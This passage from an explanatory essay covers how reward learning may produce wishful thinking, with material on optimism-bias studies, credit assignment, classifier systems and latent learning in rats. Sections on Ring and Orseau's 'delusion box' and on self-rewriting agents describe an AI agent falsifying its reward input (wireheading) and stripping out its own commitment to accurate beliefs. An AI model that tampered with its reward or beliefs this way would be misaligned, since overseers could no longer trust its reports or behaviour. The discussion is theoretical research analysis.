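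The division is less clear when finding out requires an action. Someone who glimpses a yellowish blob has to turn their head to learn whether it is a lion. Most people would turn, yet many who suspect they are behind on their taxes can't bring themselves to check. Alexander speculates that the brain handles an unfamiliar task like taxes with a mixture of both kinds of region. If reward could train the whole mixture, people could convince themselves that they had paid, and no letter from the tax office would change their minds. Even if it could train only 5 per cent, that might be enough to teach them not to look. Reward has more chances to shape political opinions, because forming one involves many small choices about which sources to read and how much to change one's mind after an unwelcome fact.

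Alexander published the best replies in *Highlights From The Comments On Motivated Reasoning And Reinforcement Learning*, where three readers objected that reinforcement learning maximises total reward. Being attacked by a lion is much worse than being frightened by one, so even a visual cortex trained by reward should learn to see lions. Alexander answered with the example of an investor who checks the price of Bitcoin every day but never sells. A green arrow feels good and a red one feels bad, and seeing the wrong colour is never punished later, yet the investor doesn't hallucinate green arrows. Something other than eventual punishment must therefore keep vision accurate, although Alexander allows that reward might train only the broad principles of vision, in which case any change large enough to flip an arrow would damage much else.

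A reader called Fox made a more theoretical objection. Reinforcement learning compares the actions available in a given situation, and when there is a lion, running away is better than staying. An agent that can't tell whether there is a lion should act on its Bayesian belief state, and an accurate belief state earns the most reward. Fox therefore attributes unopened tax letters to the reward signal, since people may dislike opening them more than the contents are worth. This argument is correct for an agent that already has the best policy and the best beliefs, but it doesn't show that a learning rule that adjusts beliefs after each fright will reach them.

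### When the reward does not depend on the reading

The walker from the first section, who reads the path as "danger" with probability 0.3 and goes out regardless, is a simple test case. A reward of −1 moved the reading's parameter by −0.35 after "danger" and by +0.15 after "safe", so the average change is

0.3 × (−0.35) + 0.7 × 0.15 = −0.105 + 0.105 = 0

The average update is zero whenever the reward r is the same for every reading. Let z be the reading and π(z) its probability. The average update is then α · r · Σ_z π(z) ∇log π(z), and the sum is zero for the same reason that subtracting a baseline leaves the average step unchanged. This also holds for random rewards if their distribution does not depend on the reading. An event that would have hurt the agent just as much under any reading therefore teaches the agent nothing about the reading on average, even though a single painful walk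 seems to teach it a great deal.

Updates that average zero can still do harm. Individual steps move the parameter, and their typical size shrinks as the probability of "danger" approaches 0 or 1, so a probability that drifts near either end tends to linger there. The agent can become almost certain of danger, or of safety, for no reason, although the updates don't systematically favour the comfortable answer.

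The two updates cancel only if the learner makes both, and a cruder rule can omit one. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Byrnes describes a learner that adjusts an agent's desires by rules of thumb. When a reward differs from what the agent expected, the learner assigns the credit or blame to whatever the agent is thinking about at the time. Suppose a similar rule adjusted the walker's reading instead of its desires. After a bad walk, the rule would blame an alarming thought about wolves if the walker had one, and would change nothing otherwise. The −0.35 update would remain and the +0.15 update would disappear, so the parameter would fall by 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.105 per bad walk on average. The walker would drift towards "safe" even though the reading never affected the reward.

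Fox describes the same mistake in organisations, where it can be hard to tell the person who brings bad news from the person who caused it. Managers who can't yet tell them apart will discourage both.

A commenter on the essay *Why Motivated Reasoning?* suggests that planning can also misplace credit. Some planners assume a good outcome and then infer what they must have done to reach it. Suppose staying up late leads to a tired morning with probability 0.8, going to bed leads to one with probability 0.2, and the planner starts out equally inclined to either. If it assumes a fresh morning, Bayes' rule lowers the probability of staying up from 0.5 to 0.2. This is sound as long as only the action changes. A careless planner may instead lower the 0.8, as if it controlled that probability, and then stay up expecting to feel fine.

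### When seeing has a price

Ned's case differs from the walker's because recognising the spider is itself frightening. Suppose a spider is there, and let q be the probability that Ned sees it. Seeing it costs him a fright, c, but he always gets away. If he doesn't see it, it bites him with probability h, and a bite costs L. His expected reward is

−q · c − (1 − q) · h · L

Raising q changes expected reward at the rate hL − c. A rule that follows the gradient of expected reward therefore strengthens seeing the spider only if hL is greater than c, that is, only if an unseen spider lowers reward more on average than the fright does.

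With c = 1 and L = 20, the threshold is h = 0.05. If 2 per cent of unseen spiders bite, the average loss from not seeing them is 0.4, which is less than c, so Ned learns not to see them. If 20 per cent bite, the loss rises to 4 and he learns to see them. Readers who expected reward to teach people to see lions were therefore right about lions, because L is enormous for them. For the Bitcoin arrow, hL is zero, so any discomfort should teach investors not to see it when it is red. Investors still see red arrows, so Alexander is probably right that this reward does not train their eyesight, at least not one arrow at a time.

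Even when reward favours sight, most of Ned's experiences make him less likely to see spiders. Under the raw rule with a step size of 0.5, starting from q = 0.5, each fright lowers his parameter by 0.25. An unseen spider that does not bite brings a reward of 0 and changes nothing. A bite raises the parameter by 5, enough to take q above 0.99. So Ned becomes steadily less likely to see spiders until the first bite, when he learns almost everything in one update, or nothing if the bite kills him.

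Delay also weakens the incentive to see. If the harm from the bite comes n steps later, the learner discounts it, and the comparison becomes γⁿhL against c. With γ = 0.9 and h = 0.2, a delay of 14 steps is enough to switch training from teaching the learner to see to teaching it not to see. A learner that looks only at the next moment ignores the delayed bite altogether. One of Alexander's readers, KJZ, drew a similar contrast between a trip to Lion Country, which may turn out badly within a few hours, and unpaid taxes, which the tax office may take years to collect.

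Training an agent's beliefs on reward is therefore not enough to cause wishful thinking. It can arise when a belief is pleasant or unpleasant in itself and this outweighs the later consequences of being wrong. A short horizon makes this more likely, because the learner counts fewer of those consequences. Wishful thinking can also arise when crude credit assignment penalizes a belief for something it did not cause.

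### Falsifying the input

An agent can also secure good news without believing anything false. AIXI's beliefs are safe from its wish for reward only as long as it cannot tamper with its own percepts. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, asked what happens when it can. They placed a "delusion box" between the agent and the rest of the world. At each step t the agent chooses an ordinary action and also a program d_t for the box. The inner environment produces an observation o_t^e, and the agent receives

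o_t = d_t(o_t^e)

A reinforcement-learning agent can program the box to report the maximum reward, 1, at every step. Suppose the agent assigns probability P to the box's existence and would average a reward of r̄ without using it. Trying the box gives an expected reward of at least P per step. Leaving it alone gives at most P · r̄ + (1 − P), since the reward is at most 1 if the box doesn't exist. The agent therefore uses the box once P exceeds 1/(2 − r̄), if not sooner. This threshold is two thirds when r̄ = 0.5. Ring and Orseau present this as an argument, not a rigorous proof, as Hibbard (2011) also notes in *Model-based Utility Functions*.

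The agent uses the delusion box because it correctly predicts what the box will do. It has to falsify only the reward, so it can leave every other observation intact and keep reasoning about the world. Ring and Orseau show why it would want to, using a version in which the environment can overwrite the agent's code. In a simplified case, they find that the optimal reinforcement-learning agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive. It collects a reward of 1 at every step for as long as it stays intact, so it needs accurate beliefs about anything that might damage it. An agent that couldn't see threats, as Ned can't see spiders, would be bad at protecting the box.

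Other agents lose more by using the box. An agent that aims to observe a particular goal, or to predict its next observation correctly, has to replace the observations themselves, so it can no longer see its environment. Only an agent that seeks knowledge avoids constant use of the box, because it learns nothing about the environment from signals it produces itself.

The reinforcement-learning agent's fault is in its policy and the objective behind it. Better inference wouldn't help, because the agent has already inferred correctly that the box gives reward. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) distinguishes an inner reward from the reward the agent observes. If the agent rigs its sensor to output 1, the observed reward is 1 whatever the inner reward is.

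Declining to look is a milder way to control one's input. Alexander recalls being on a diet and walking through the kitchen of friends who sometimes leave brownies out. He glanced only at the edge of the counter, where the brownies were least likely to be. This kind of avoidance can't make a Bayesian more hopeful on average. If someone thinks a tax letter has a 0.7 probability of containing bad news, opening it has a 0.7 chance of raising that probability to 1 and a 0.3 chance of lowering it to 0. The average is still 0.7, so leaving the letter sealed only preserves the existing belief, and a person who dreads a letter presumably already expects bad news.

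Another of Alexander's readers suggests that evolution made a possible lion scarier than a visible one, so that looking brings relief. The unease does not have to be that strong. If the chance of a lion is 5 per cent and seeing one carries a penalty of 1, the average penalty for looking is 0.05, so looking is worthwhile if it relieves unease greater than 0.05.

### Good news and bad news

Avoidance alone is therefore poor evidence of wishful belief. A better test is to give people the news and measure how their beliefs change. In the usual design, participants estimate the probability that a bad event, such as card fraud, will happen to them, then see a statistic for people like them and estimate again. The statistic is good news if it is lower than their first estimate and bad news if it is higher.

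Sharot, Korn and Dolan (2011), in *How unrealistic optimism is maintained in the face of reality*, found that 79 per cent of participants revised their estimates more after good news than after bad. Brain scans showed that the brain tracked errors less well when correcting them would have reduced optimism, which may explain the difference. Shah (2012), in *Toward a Neurobiology of Unrealistic Optimism*, describes a later experiment by Sharot's group with L-DOPA, a drug that boosts dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in learning from reward. The drug increased the optimism bias, apparently by weakening the response to bad news.

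A weakness of the design is that a rational person may respond unequally to the two kinds of news. Suppose a woman believes that 40 per cent of people suffer a burglary and puts her own risk at half that, 20 per cent, because she lives on a quiet street. She then learns that the average is 30 per cent. By her own reasoning this is good news, and her estimate should fall to 15 per cent. But since 30 is higher than 20, the researchers class it as bad news and conclude that she has changed her estimate in the wrong direction.

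Critics went further and claimed that optimistic updating does not exist. In *How Robust Is the Optimistic Update Bias for Estimating Self-Risk* (2014), Garrett and Sharot had already found that prior beliefs could account for unequal updating about risks to the population, but not about risks to oneself. In *Optimistic update bias holds firm* (2017), they argued that the critics' methods were flawed and reported the bias for both positive and negative life events.

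Sharot had a stake in both replies, so other tests are stronger evidence. *Valence-Dependent Belief Updating* (2017) compared participants with a simulated Bayesian who started from the same beliefs. The participants updated more after good news, whereas the simulated Bayesian updated more after bad news. Burton and colleagues had reported in 2022 that the same asymmetry appeared for neutral events, which people have no reason to be optimistic about, suggesting that the method itself might produce it. *There is no belief update bias for neutral events* (2023) failed to replicate that result. The bias for personal risks looks real, though its size depends on how researchers model a person's prior beliefs.

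In *Behavioural and neural characterization of optimistic reinforcement learning*, Lefebvre, Lebreton and colleagues (2017) avoided much of this trouble by setting the probabilities themselves. Participants chose between abstract symbols presented in four pairs, and each pair appeared 24 times. Each symbol paid €0.50 with probability 0.25 or 0.75. When participants didn't win, they received nothing in one experiment (50 people) and lost €0.50 in another (35 people).

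The researchers fitted two versions of the value learner's rule, Q ← Q + α (r − Q), to each person's choices. One used a single step size α, and the other used α⁺ when the outcome was better than expected and α⁻ when it was worse. The version with two step sizes fitted better overall, even after a penalty for its extra parameter.

| | Step size after good surprises (α⁺) | Step size after bad surprises (α⁻) |
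|---|---|---|
| Win or nothing, all 50 people | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| Win or nothing, the 25 whom the two-step version fitted better | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| Win or nothing, the other 25 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| Win or lose, all 35 people | 0.45 | 0.18 |

Half of the people in the first experiment showed no clear bias. The rest mainly neglected bad surprises, and did not overreact to good ones. When both symbols in a pair gave a reward only a quarter of the time, the biased group chose their preferred symbol on 73 per cent of trials, compared with 62 per cent for the others. When one symbol was better, the two groups chose it about equally often, so the bias did no visible harm there.

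The step sizes also show how far such a learner's estimates would drift. Count a win as 1 and nothing as 0. If a symbol wins with probability p, upward and downward corrections balance when

Q = p α⁺ / (p α⁺ + (1 − p) α⁻)

For p = 0.25, equal step sizes give the correct value of 0.25. The average step sizes for all 50 people give 0.35, and those for the biased group give 0.69. These figures are rough because they treat a group's average as if it were one person's and assume many more trials than anyone had.

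This learner fails the test of exchanging the rewards. The exchange turns wins into blanks and blanks into wins, so an unbiased estimate of 0.25 becomes 0.75, which expresses the same belief. The biased estimate of 0.35 becomes 0.83, but it would have to become 0.65 to express the same belief. Each correction still moves the estimate towards the reward received, so reward serves as evidence, but the learner gives more weight to wins than to blanks.

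That mechanism differs from Ned's. The experiment doesn't show that people's beliefs grew stronger because the beliefs felt good. Lefebvre and colleagues also couldn't tell whether people learned more from good surprises because the surprises were good or because they confirmed the choice just made. If confirmation is the reason, desire may have little effect on this learning.

### Belief as an unconscious wager

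Rigoli (2026), in *Bayes or Pascal?*, offers a formal account in which desire affects belief without corrupting the inference underneath. An unconscious process first uses Bayes' rule to compute the probability of each hypothesis H. It then assigns a value V(A, H) to accepting hypothesis A when H is true, and averages:

V(A) = Σ_H V(A, H) · P(H | evidence)

The hypothesis with the highest average value becomes the person's conscious belief. In Rigoli's example, someone's evidence gives a probability of only 0.2 that climate change is real. Accepting that it is real is worth 10 if true and 2 if false, so the average value is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6. If accepting that climate change is a hoax is worth 2 on average, the person believes in climate change. The gap between the two values, 1.6, is the person's confidence. Under this rule, a large enough bribe could make someone believe anything,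 so Rigoli assumes that values level off as payoffs grow.

Unlike most theories of motivated reasoning, this one predicts no general bias towards optimism. Suppose a person would be delighted if climate change were a hoax. That delight depends on the climate, not on what the person believes, so it adds the same amount to the value of believing climate change is a hoax as to the value of believing it is real, and cancels out. As in the walker example, a reward that doesn't depend on the reading can't favour either reading. Only the incentives attached to holding a belief make a difference, such as the approval of friends or the harm from acting on a mistake.

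Such incentives can also make people more pessimistic. Rigoli cites a 2009 study by Harris and colleagues in which participants read about a child who picks apples in an orchard where some of the fruit is deadly. They judged a poisoning more likely if the child's father could respond to their estimate by building a fence than if he could do nothing. When a warning can save a life, missing a danger does far more harm than raising a false alarm. The same reasoning would make Ned jumpy. If a fifth of unseen spiders bite and a black shape has a 30 per cent chance of being a spider, he loses 0.3 × 0.2 × 20 = 1.2 on average by ignoring it, but only 1, from the fright, by treating it as a spider. Seeing a spider therefore gives him a higher average reward, even though the shape probably isn't one.

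Rigoli considers the evidence for a general optimism bias mixed, and the evidence for these unequal penalties more consistent but still limited. The orchard result may also reflect what people think it prudent to say, not what they believe. Rigoli presents no new experiment, and admits that the model is flexible enough to be partly a "just so" story. *An Active Inference Model of the Optimism Bias* (2025) reproduces the unequal response to good and bad news in simulated agents with varying degrees of built-in optimism. Its most optimistic agents resembled 14 healthy people from an earlier experiment, and less optimistic ones resembled 15 people with depression. This is a small sample for choosing between theories.

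Rigoli's account and Ned's story lead to different predictions about what happens when the incentives change. On Rigoli's account, if a friend's approval is all that keeps someone from accepting climate change, the unconscious probability is still there, and the belief can change as soon as the friendship ends. Ned has no accurate estimate to return to, so if the spiders in his part of the outback become more dangerous, he has to learn to see them again, probably by being bitten.

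## Why prediction and action are usually learned from separate signals

Ned stopped seeing spiders because a single signal trained his whole brain. An obvious remedy is to use reward to train only his actions, and to train his perception for accuracy. In *Reward Is Not Enough*, Byrnes argues that real brains do something like this to avoid wishful thinking. Abram Demski gives a different reason in *The Credit Assignment Problem*. Demski argues that an agent can't work out how to improve from reward alone, so it has to get that information from a part of itself that has learned to predict. Demski calls the idea intuitive and conjectural, and gave up part of it after readers objected.

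### One forecast and one walk

Demski defines credit assignment as the problem of using feedback to improve a strategy. Demski assumes that learning requires an update, a direction of change that is more likely than not to be an improvement.

Every observation lets a predictor work out which way its prediction should have changed. Suppose a forecaster gives rain a probability of 0.3 and it rains. The forecast should have been higher. If the penalty is the squared distance from the truth, the forecaster's penalty is 0.49, and a forecast of 0.4 would have reduced it to 0.36. The forecaster can calculate this without issuing the second forecast, because the rain determines the penalty for every possible forecast.

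An actor learns much less from one attempt. A walker who takes the left path and receives 0.5 doesn't know whether the right path would have given 0.2 or 0.9, so can't tell whether to go left more or less often. The walker may not even know which choice led to the 0.5. In Demski's example, the decisive action comes at time 12 and the payoff at time 32, with 19 other actions in between.

Demski concludes that an agent learning to act has to get its direction of improvement from another source, its predictions of reward. It first learns to predict how much reward is coming by comparing its predictions with what happens, then shifts its policy towards actions that raise the predicted reward. Demski calls the missing direction the "gradient gap", since a gradient is the usual mathematical form of such a direction.

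When a company loses money, its managers need a model of how the business works to decide what to change, because the profit figure alone does not identify the cause. If the accounts show that sales held steady while production costs rose, the managers may look at the factory and leave the sales team alone. If a recession has hit the whole industry, they may decide that the loss is not evidence of a bad strategy and change nothing.

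One reader of *The Credit Assignment Problem* suggested using the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a joint payoff. It credits each member with what that member adds, averaged over all the orders in which the group could form. Demski replied that an agent can't calculate this without knowing what the smaller groups would have earned. An agent that can't rerun the past would need a model to find out. Another reader observed that the effect of removing a part is a poor guide to improvement. For example, people die without blood, but a healthy person wouldn't necessarily benefit from more of it.

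The premise about predictors is weaker than it looks. If the walker goes left, it sees nothing that could correct its prediction about the right path. The Bayesian agent that never pulled the better arm had this problem, even though it updated its predictor perfectly. Predictions of total future reward are also harder to correct than forecasts of tomorrow's weather, because most of that reward has yet to arrive. A learned predictor therefore gives the walker a direction but doesn't supply the missing observations.

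### Policy gradients without episodes

REINFORCE, an apparent counterexample, learns to act without predicting anything. Demski argued that it usually works only because someone has supplied a good model in another form. Researchers often train such agents in a simulator, which they can run as often as they like. They also divide the agent's experience into episodes, such as single games of chess, and assume that actions in one episode don't affect rewards in another, whereas an animal's life isn't divided into separate episodes.

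When a commenter argued that REINFORCE is a one-level learner, Demski quoted Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, which defines the method only for episodes. The method makes all its updates after an episode ends, so an agent in a single endless episode would never learn anything.

A reader whom Demski calls Rohin proposed a version without episodes. Each time a reward r_t arrives, the agent reinforces all its past actions, with a weight that shrinks as they recede into the past:

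θ ← θ + α · r_t · Σ_k γ^k ∇_θ log π(a_{t−k} | s_{t−k}; θ)

An action taken 20 steps before the reward gets about 12 per cent of the latest action's weight when γ = 0.9, and about 82 per cent when γ = 0.99.

Under this rule, a single action receives a total of r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + ..., the discounted sum of the rewards that followed it. The shrinking weight can therefore represent how much the agent cares about later rewards, without assuming anything about what caused them. A punishment that the agent could not have avoided will still discourage whatever it did beforehand, but these errors should average out. Demski first saw the weight as a fixed and rather bad model of the world, in which recent actions are always the most likely causes, but later accepted the rule as a "plausible counterexample" and agreed that learners with a separate predictor may do better only in degree.

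The remaining assumption is that situations recur. Both sides of the exchange doubted that anyone could prove much about the rule, but Baxter and Bartlett had analysed a close relative of it in *Infinite-Horizon Policy-Gradient Estimation* (2001). They showed that its estimates approach the true gradient of average reward as γ approaches 1, provided that every policy eventually settles into a stable pattern of visits to states. The estimates also become noisier as γ rises. Demski worries that the real world may take longer than the lifetime of the universe to settle into such a pattern. A neural network can rely on similar situations instead of identical ones, but its success then depends on which situations it treats as similar.

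### Trying whole policies

Glasmachers and Schmidhuber's *Optimal Direct Policy Search* describes an algorithm that uses no gradients, which Demski found very dumb compared with AIXI. In round n, it tests N_n programs as policies for E_n episodes each, then uses the one with the best average score for X_n episodes. All three numbers grow without limit, as does the computing time each program receives.

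The proof needs E_n to grow faster than N_n, so that the average scores become reliable faster than new candidates appear. If σ² bounds the variance of the scores, the chance that any average is wrong by ε/4 or more is at most

(N_n / E_n) · 16σ² / ε²

which shrinks to zero. X_n must also grow faster than N_n · E_n, so that testing takes up a vanishing share of the agent's time. Under these conditions, the average reward converges to the best that any computable policy can achieve.

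Glasmachers and Schmidhuber tried the method on a grid with 48 squares and an exit. The agent sees only a 0 or a 1 in each square. It has two actions, one for moving left and one for moving right, but they swap roles in half of the rows and have the opposite effect 30 per cent of the time. The best policy needs only the last three observations, so it fits in a table with eight entries. It was the 128th policy on the list, so it was available from round 13, but performance became stable only after about round 20. In round 20, the algorithm tests 200 policies for about 61 episodes each, or about 12,000 episodes in all, and then uses the best one for more than two million episodes.

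The experiment supports Demski's point about efficiency, and Glasmachers and Schmidhuber don't claim that the method is practical. The experiment also shows a disadvantage of learning to predict first. The table of eight entries is much simpler than the values of the 49 states, which would be hard to learn from single bits. When the right behaviour is simple but the world is complex, an agent may waste effort by modelling the world. Glasmachers and Schmidhuber suggest that people in very unfamiliar situations begin with trial and error, and plan once they have seen enough to build a model.

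The algorithm is a limited counterexample because it must give each policy a fresh start. The proof ensures this by assuming that every policy finishes the task within a bounded average time.

### One life, with an undo button

*On Learning How to Learn Learning Strategies* (Schmidhuber, 1995) describes a learner that lives only once and can never restart. The learner can rewrite its own policy, including the part that decides how to rewrite it. It saves the old version before each change, and keeps the change only as long as reward has come in faster since then than it did before.

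Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering (1997), in *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement*, state the test precisely. Let R(t) be all the reward received up to time t, and let t_1, t_2 and so on be the times of the changes still in force. After each check, these must satisfy

R(t)/t < [R(t) − R(t_1)] / (t − t_1) < [R(t) − R(t_2)] / (t − t_2) < …

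Suppose the learner has collected 30 units of reward by step 100. It changed its policy at step 40, when it had 6 units, and again at step 80, when it had 24. Since step 80 it has earned 6 units in 20 steps, or 0.3 per step. Since step 40 it has earned 24 units in 60 steps, or 0.4 per step. The second change fails the test because 0.3 is less than 0.4, so the learner undoes it. It keeps the first change because 0.4 is more than the lifetime average of 0.3.

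This learner needs neither episodes nor a world that returns to the same states. It can't observe what another policy would have earned, so it compares its reward with its own past reward instead. That works only if the past is a fair comparison. Demski imagines an environment that subtracts the current time from every reward, so reward falls steadily whatever the agent does. At step 1,000, the learner keeps the first change on its list only if that change has added more than 500 units of reward per step, and by step 2,000 it must have added more than 1,000. The learner therefore eventually undoes any change that adds a fixed amount of reward per step. AIXI would have no difficulty, because it could learn that the decline doesn't depend on its actions.

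Even in a more forgiving environment, the learner judges each change by a single period of experience. Demski compares it to a person who responds to a bad period by forgetting everything they have learned since some point before it began. Schmidhuber and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot guarantee the best policy or any particular speed of improvement.

The design is attractive for anyone who wants reward to govern the whole agent. Schmidhuber and colleagues treat learning algorithms as ordinary actions, so the agent can run a Bayesian analysis of its past just as it can turn left. If the analysis takes too long for what it contributes, the reward per step falls and the agent may abandon the policy that led to it. Accuracy has no special status, though the 1995 version does protect its top-level credit assignment strategy, which the learner can't modify. This strategy only counts reward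 and time and predicts nothing, but without it the learner could give itself credit for anything.

### Many lives at once

Demski concedes that evolution also learns to act without learning to predict. A commenter asked why a designer with a good reward function couldn't copy evolution, since evolution also had to assign credit among the parts of an organism.

Demski answers that evolution has more information than a single learner. A population of 1,000 genomes yields 1,000 results each generation, which show how different designs fared at the same time. To get similar information, a single agent would need to take several actions at once and receive a separate reward for each. It can't do this in one life unless it has a model of what the other actions would have brought. An individual animal also can't learn from natural selection, because selection works through its death or failure to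 reproduce. To improve within its lifetime, it needs some other source of direction.

### One error, used twice

Actor-critic learning is the method that best fits Demski's argument. After each step, the agent uses the critic's estimates V to compute how far things have turned out better or worse than expected:

δ = r + γ V(s′) − V(s)

Suppose the walker stands at a fork with value 0.5, goes left, receives 0 and arrives at a place with value 0.8. With γ = 0.9, δ is 0 + 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.22. The critic raises its estimate for the fork by a fraction of δ, and the actor makes "left" more likely by an amount proportional to δ. The walker has received no reward yet, so both updates come from the learned values.

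The same 0.22 trains both the critic and the actor, so calling their signals separate is slightly misleading. The critic uses it as evidence, to bring a prediction closer to what followed, while the actor uses it as an objective, to repeat whatever went well. The critic must keep using it only as evidence. If the learning rule could adjust V to make δ large, it could overvalue every place the walker reaches, and any move would then count as having gone well.

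A critic can greatly reduce the number of trials that plain policy gradients need. Suppose an action adds 0.1 to the total reward, which also varies for unrelated reasons with a standard deviation of 5. The agent needs about 20,000 trials with the action and 20,000 without it before the difference is twice its standard error. If a critic predicts most of the variation, leaving an unexplained part with a standard deviation of 0.5, the agent needs only about 200 of each. Demski concedes that the advantage may be one of degree, but much of the practical case for a critic still holds, because an animal is unlikely to survive thousands of encounters with a predator while it learns what to do.

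### Rules that paid one another

In the 1970s John Holland, who had recently invented genetic algorithms, began work on classifier systems, an early attempt to let payoff govern every part of a learning system. Classifier systems consist of many small rules of the form "if this condition holds, do that". Some rules act on the world, while others send messages that activate further rules. In *Properties of the Bucket Brigade Algorithm*, Holland (1985) describes the difficulty as deciding which early rules deserve credit for "setting the stage" for a later success.

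In Holland's solution, each rule has a strength that works like money. When a rule is activated, it gives part of its strength to the rules that activated it, and those rules give part of theirs to their own predecessors the next time they are activated. Outside reward goes to the rules that are active when it arrives, and over many repetitions it passes back along the chain.

A simple case shows why this might work. Suppose rule B activates rule C, C receives a reward of 10, and every rule gives up a tenth of its strength each time it is activated. C's strength settles at 100, where the 10 it gives up equals the reward it receives. That 10 goes to B, so B's strength also settles at 100, although B never receives a reward directly.

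Now add rule P, which repeats B's message to C after B sends it. If C divides its payment equally between the senders, B and P each receive 5 and settle at a strength of 50, even though P has contributed nothing. With three copies of P, B's strength would fall to 25, and a rival rule could displace it. The copies would then have no message to repeat, and C would go unused.

Demski reports that classifier systems suffered from parasites of this kind, which gained strength by activating useful rules without helping, and that the problem was hard to solve. Baum and Durdanovic (2000) wrote that classifier systems had never succeeded in their goal, and proposed a different artificial economy to replace Holland's. Hayashi and Suematsu also called the systems disappointing, and blamed credit assignment and a mismatch between the strength of individual rules and the performance of the whole set.

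One group of researchers responded by abandoning payments between rules. In their "Pittsburgh style" systems, whole sets of rules compete and survive according to their overall performance. Demski compares Holland's approach to a company that promotes and fires individuals, and the Pittsburgh approach to customers choosing between companies. A parasite gains nothing from its neighbours' success if the set does no better with it than without it. But these systems have to test complete sets of rules, so they give up Holland's aim of learning continuously from experience.

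If an agent kept whichever beliefs were active before a reward, it could keep a belief just because that belief was active at the right moment, as with P. Learning by prediction avoids this because the agent compares each belief with what happened and ignores how much reward followed. This is Demski's reason for keeping an "incorruptible" layer of belief that learns only from accuracy and then guides the rest.

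But the parasites also have a narrower explanation, which is that Holland's payments were a poor estimate of what each rule contributed. Demski describes backpropagation as the correct version of what Holland was trying to do. A method that measured P's effect on the reward would return zero. Classifier systems are therefore good evidence against crude payments, but they don't rule out an agent that updates its beliefs from reward by a better method.

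### Is a divided agent a problem?

Demski argues that agents seem to need a protected predictor, but complains that one part of the agent then pursues reward while the other pursues accuracy, which Demski suggests makes it two agents. A commenter replied that a predictor doesn't pursue anything. It follows a fixed procedure that happens to improve its predictions, and it never considers which beliefs would score best over its lifetime. Demski agreed that the description had been too dramatic. The agent must still not be free to interfere with the procedure, or it could corrupt its own training.

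A more practical complaint about strict separation is that an agent doesn't have time to predict everything, and only its aims can determine what it should learn about first. A robot that carries coffee, for example, does better to predict the movements of people than the patterns of dust on the floor. But if the agent's aims can influence the predictor, they might also distort it, and strict separation would prevent both the guidance and the distortion.

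A comment on *The Credit Assignment Problem* describes how the reward-seeking part of the brain might influence beliefs without controlling them. This part can choose where to look, what to read and whom to talk to, and can affect how often the brain replays a memory and how strongly it learns from an event. On this account, which involves the brain chemical acetylcholine, updates always move towards greater accuracy, but they are large when accuracy is useful and tiny when it isn't. Other mechanisms, which the reward-seeking part can't switch off, also mark certain events as important.

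This arrangement is safe only if the agent fixes the size of the update before it sees the outcome, a condition missing from the comment. The agent may then learn slowly about dull subjects, but its estimates still settle on the right average. If the update is larger after good news than after bad, the estimates settle too high, as they would for the people who learned more from wins than from blanks.

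Demski's most speculative objection concerns agents that can rewrite themselves. Researchers say a design "tiles" if an agent with it would choose to build successors with the same design. An agent that wants only reward might see its commitment to accuracy as an obstacle and remove it. Doing so would destroy the arrangement that had allowed it to pursue reward competently.

Byrnes replies in *Reward Is Not Enough* that an agent can be content with parts that don't share its goals. Someone who owns a copy of AlphaZero, a program trained to win board games, wouldn't want to retrain it to promote world peace. A pocket calculator is useful because it adds correctly, whatever answer its owner hopes for. Byrnes would refuse to retrain the sensory parts of his own brain on the signal that trains his plans, because he wants to perceive what is actually there.

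That reply depends on what the agent wants. Byrnes cares about the state of the world, and an accurate picture helps him change it. An agent that cared about its own estimate of how well things were going could get what it wanted more easily by editing the estimate. The reply also assumes that the separate part is not a powerful agent with its own plans. Byrnes accepts that badly matched parts can conflict, as when a hiker knows that a narrow footbridge is safe but turns back because an older part of the brain treats it as dangerous.

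In the comments, the two positions nearly agree. A young agent is too incompetent to tamper with its beliefs, and a mature one may understand why it shouldn't. Byrnes calls the period in between the "Fraught Valley", when the agent is clever enough to do damage but doesn't yet understand why it should refrain. Demski adds that a predictor is harder to deceive if it has access to the rest of the agent's plans, because it can then allow for the deception. This would not help if the agent tampered with the inputs.

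Byrnes's best example of useful division is a young bird that has to learn to sing and decide how much time to spend practising. A better sound should bring more reward to the part of its brain that controls the song, but a worse sound should make practice more rewarding for the part that allocates time, because a bad singer has more to learn. No single reward can do both jobs. Rewarding improvement fails too, since a bird that improves slowly would give up when it most needed to continue. Byrnes says that evolution solved the problem by sending different signals to different parts of the bird's brain. If so, an agent may need several signals even within its policy, as well as separate signals for prediction and action.

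Some researchers reject the boundary between prediction and action. According to predictive processing, a theory of the brain, a person moves an arm by strongly predicting how the movement will feel, and the muscles make the prediction come true. One kind of learning might then cover both perception and action. Demski thinks the theory at least attempts to close the gap, but suspects that it hides the problem by moving everything into belief. The brain would still have to learn to predict successful movements, and something would have to make it predict success when an accurate forecast would be failure.

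### Rats that learned without food

Blodgett's 1929 experiment, *The Effect of the Introduction of Reward upon the Maze Performance of Rats*, separated learning about a place from learning to do something there. Hungry rats ran a maze once a day. One group found food at the end from the first day. A second group was fed later in its home cages for six days and first found food in the maze on the seventh. A third group first found food there on the third day.

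The rats that found no food kept making many wrong turns and seemed to be learning little. Once they found food, their errors fell steeply within a day or so. They seem to have learned the layout while they wandered, but used it only when they had a reason to reach the end. Psychologists call this latent learning.

In *Introduction and Removal of Reward, and Maze Performance in Rats* (1930), Tolman and Honzik repeated the experiment with a maze that had 14 choice points. One group always found food, another never did, and a third found it from the 11th day on. On the 12th day, the third group made about as few errors as the rats rewarded from the start.

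A learner that used only REINFORCE could not have done this. It would have learned nothing in the first ten days, when there was no reward, and the food on the 11th day would have strengthened every turn of that day's run, including the wrong ones. The rats needed only one rewarded run, but this learner would have needed many more to tell the right turns from the wrong ones.

The unfed rats in these experiments may still have learned from some reward. Leaving a maze may be pleasant in itself, and the rats in Tolman and Honzik's study that never found food also improved a little. But such a weak reward can't easily explain why performance changed so suddenly when the food appeared. A model of the maze that the rats built from their own movements explains this change well.

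### Two errors in the brain

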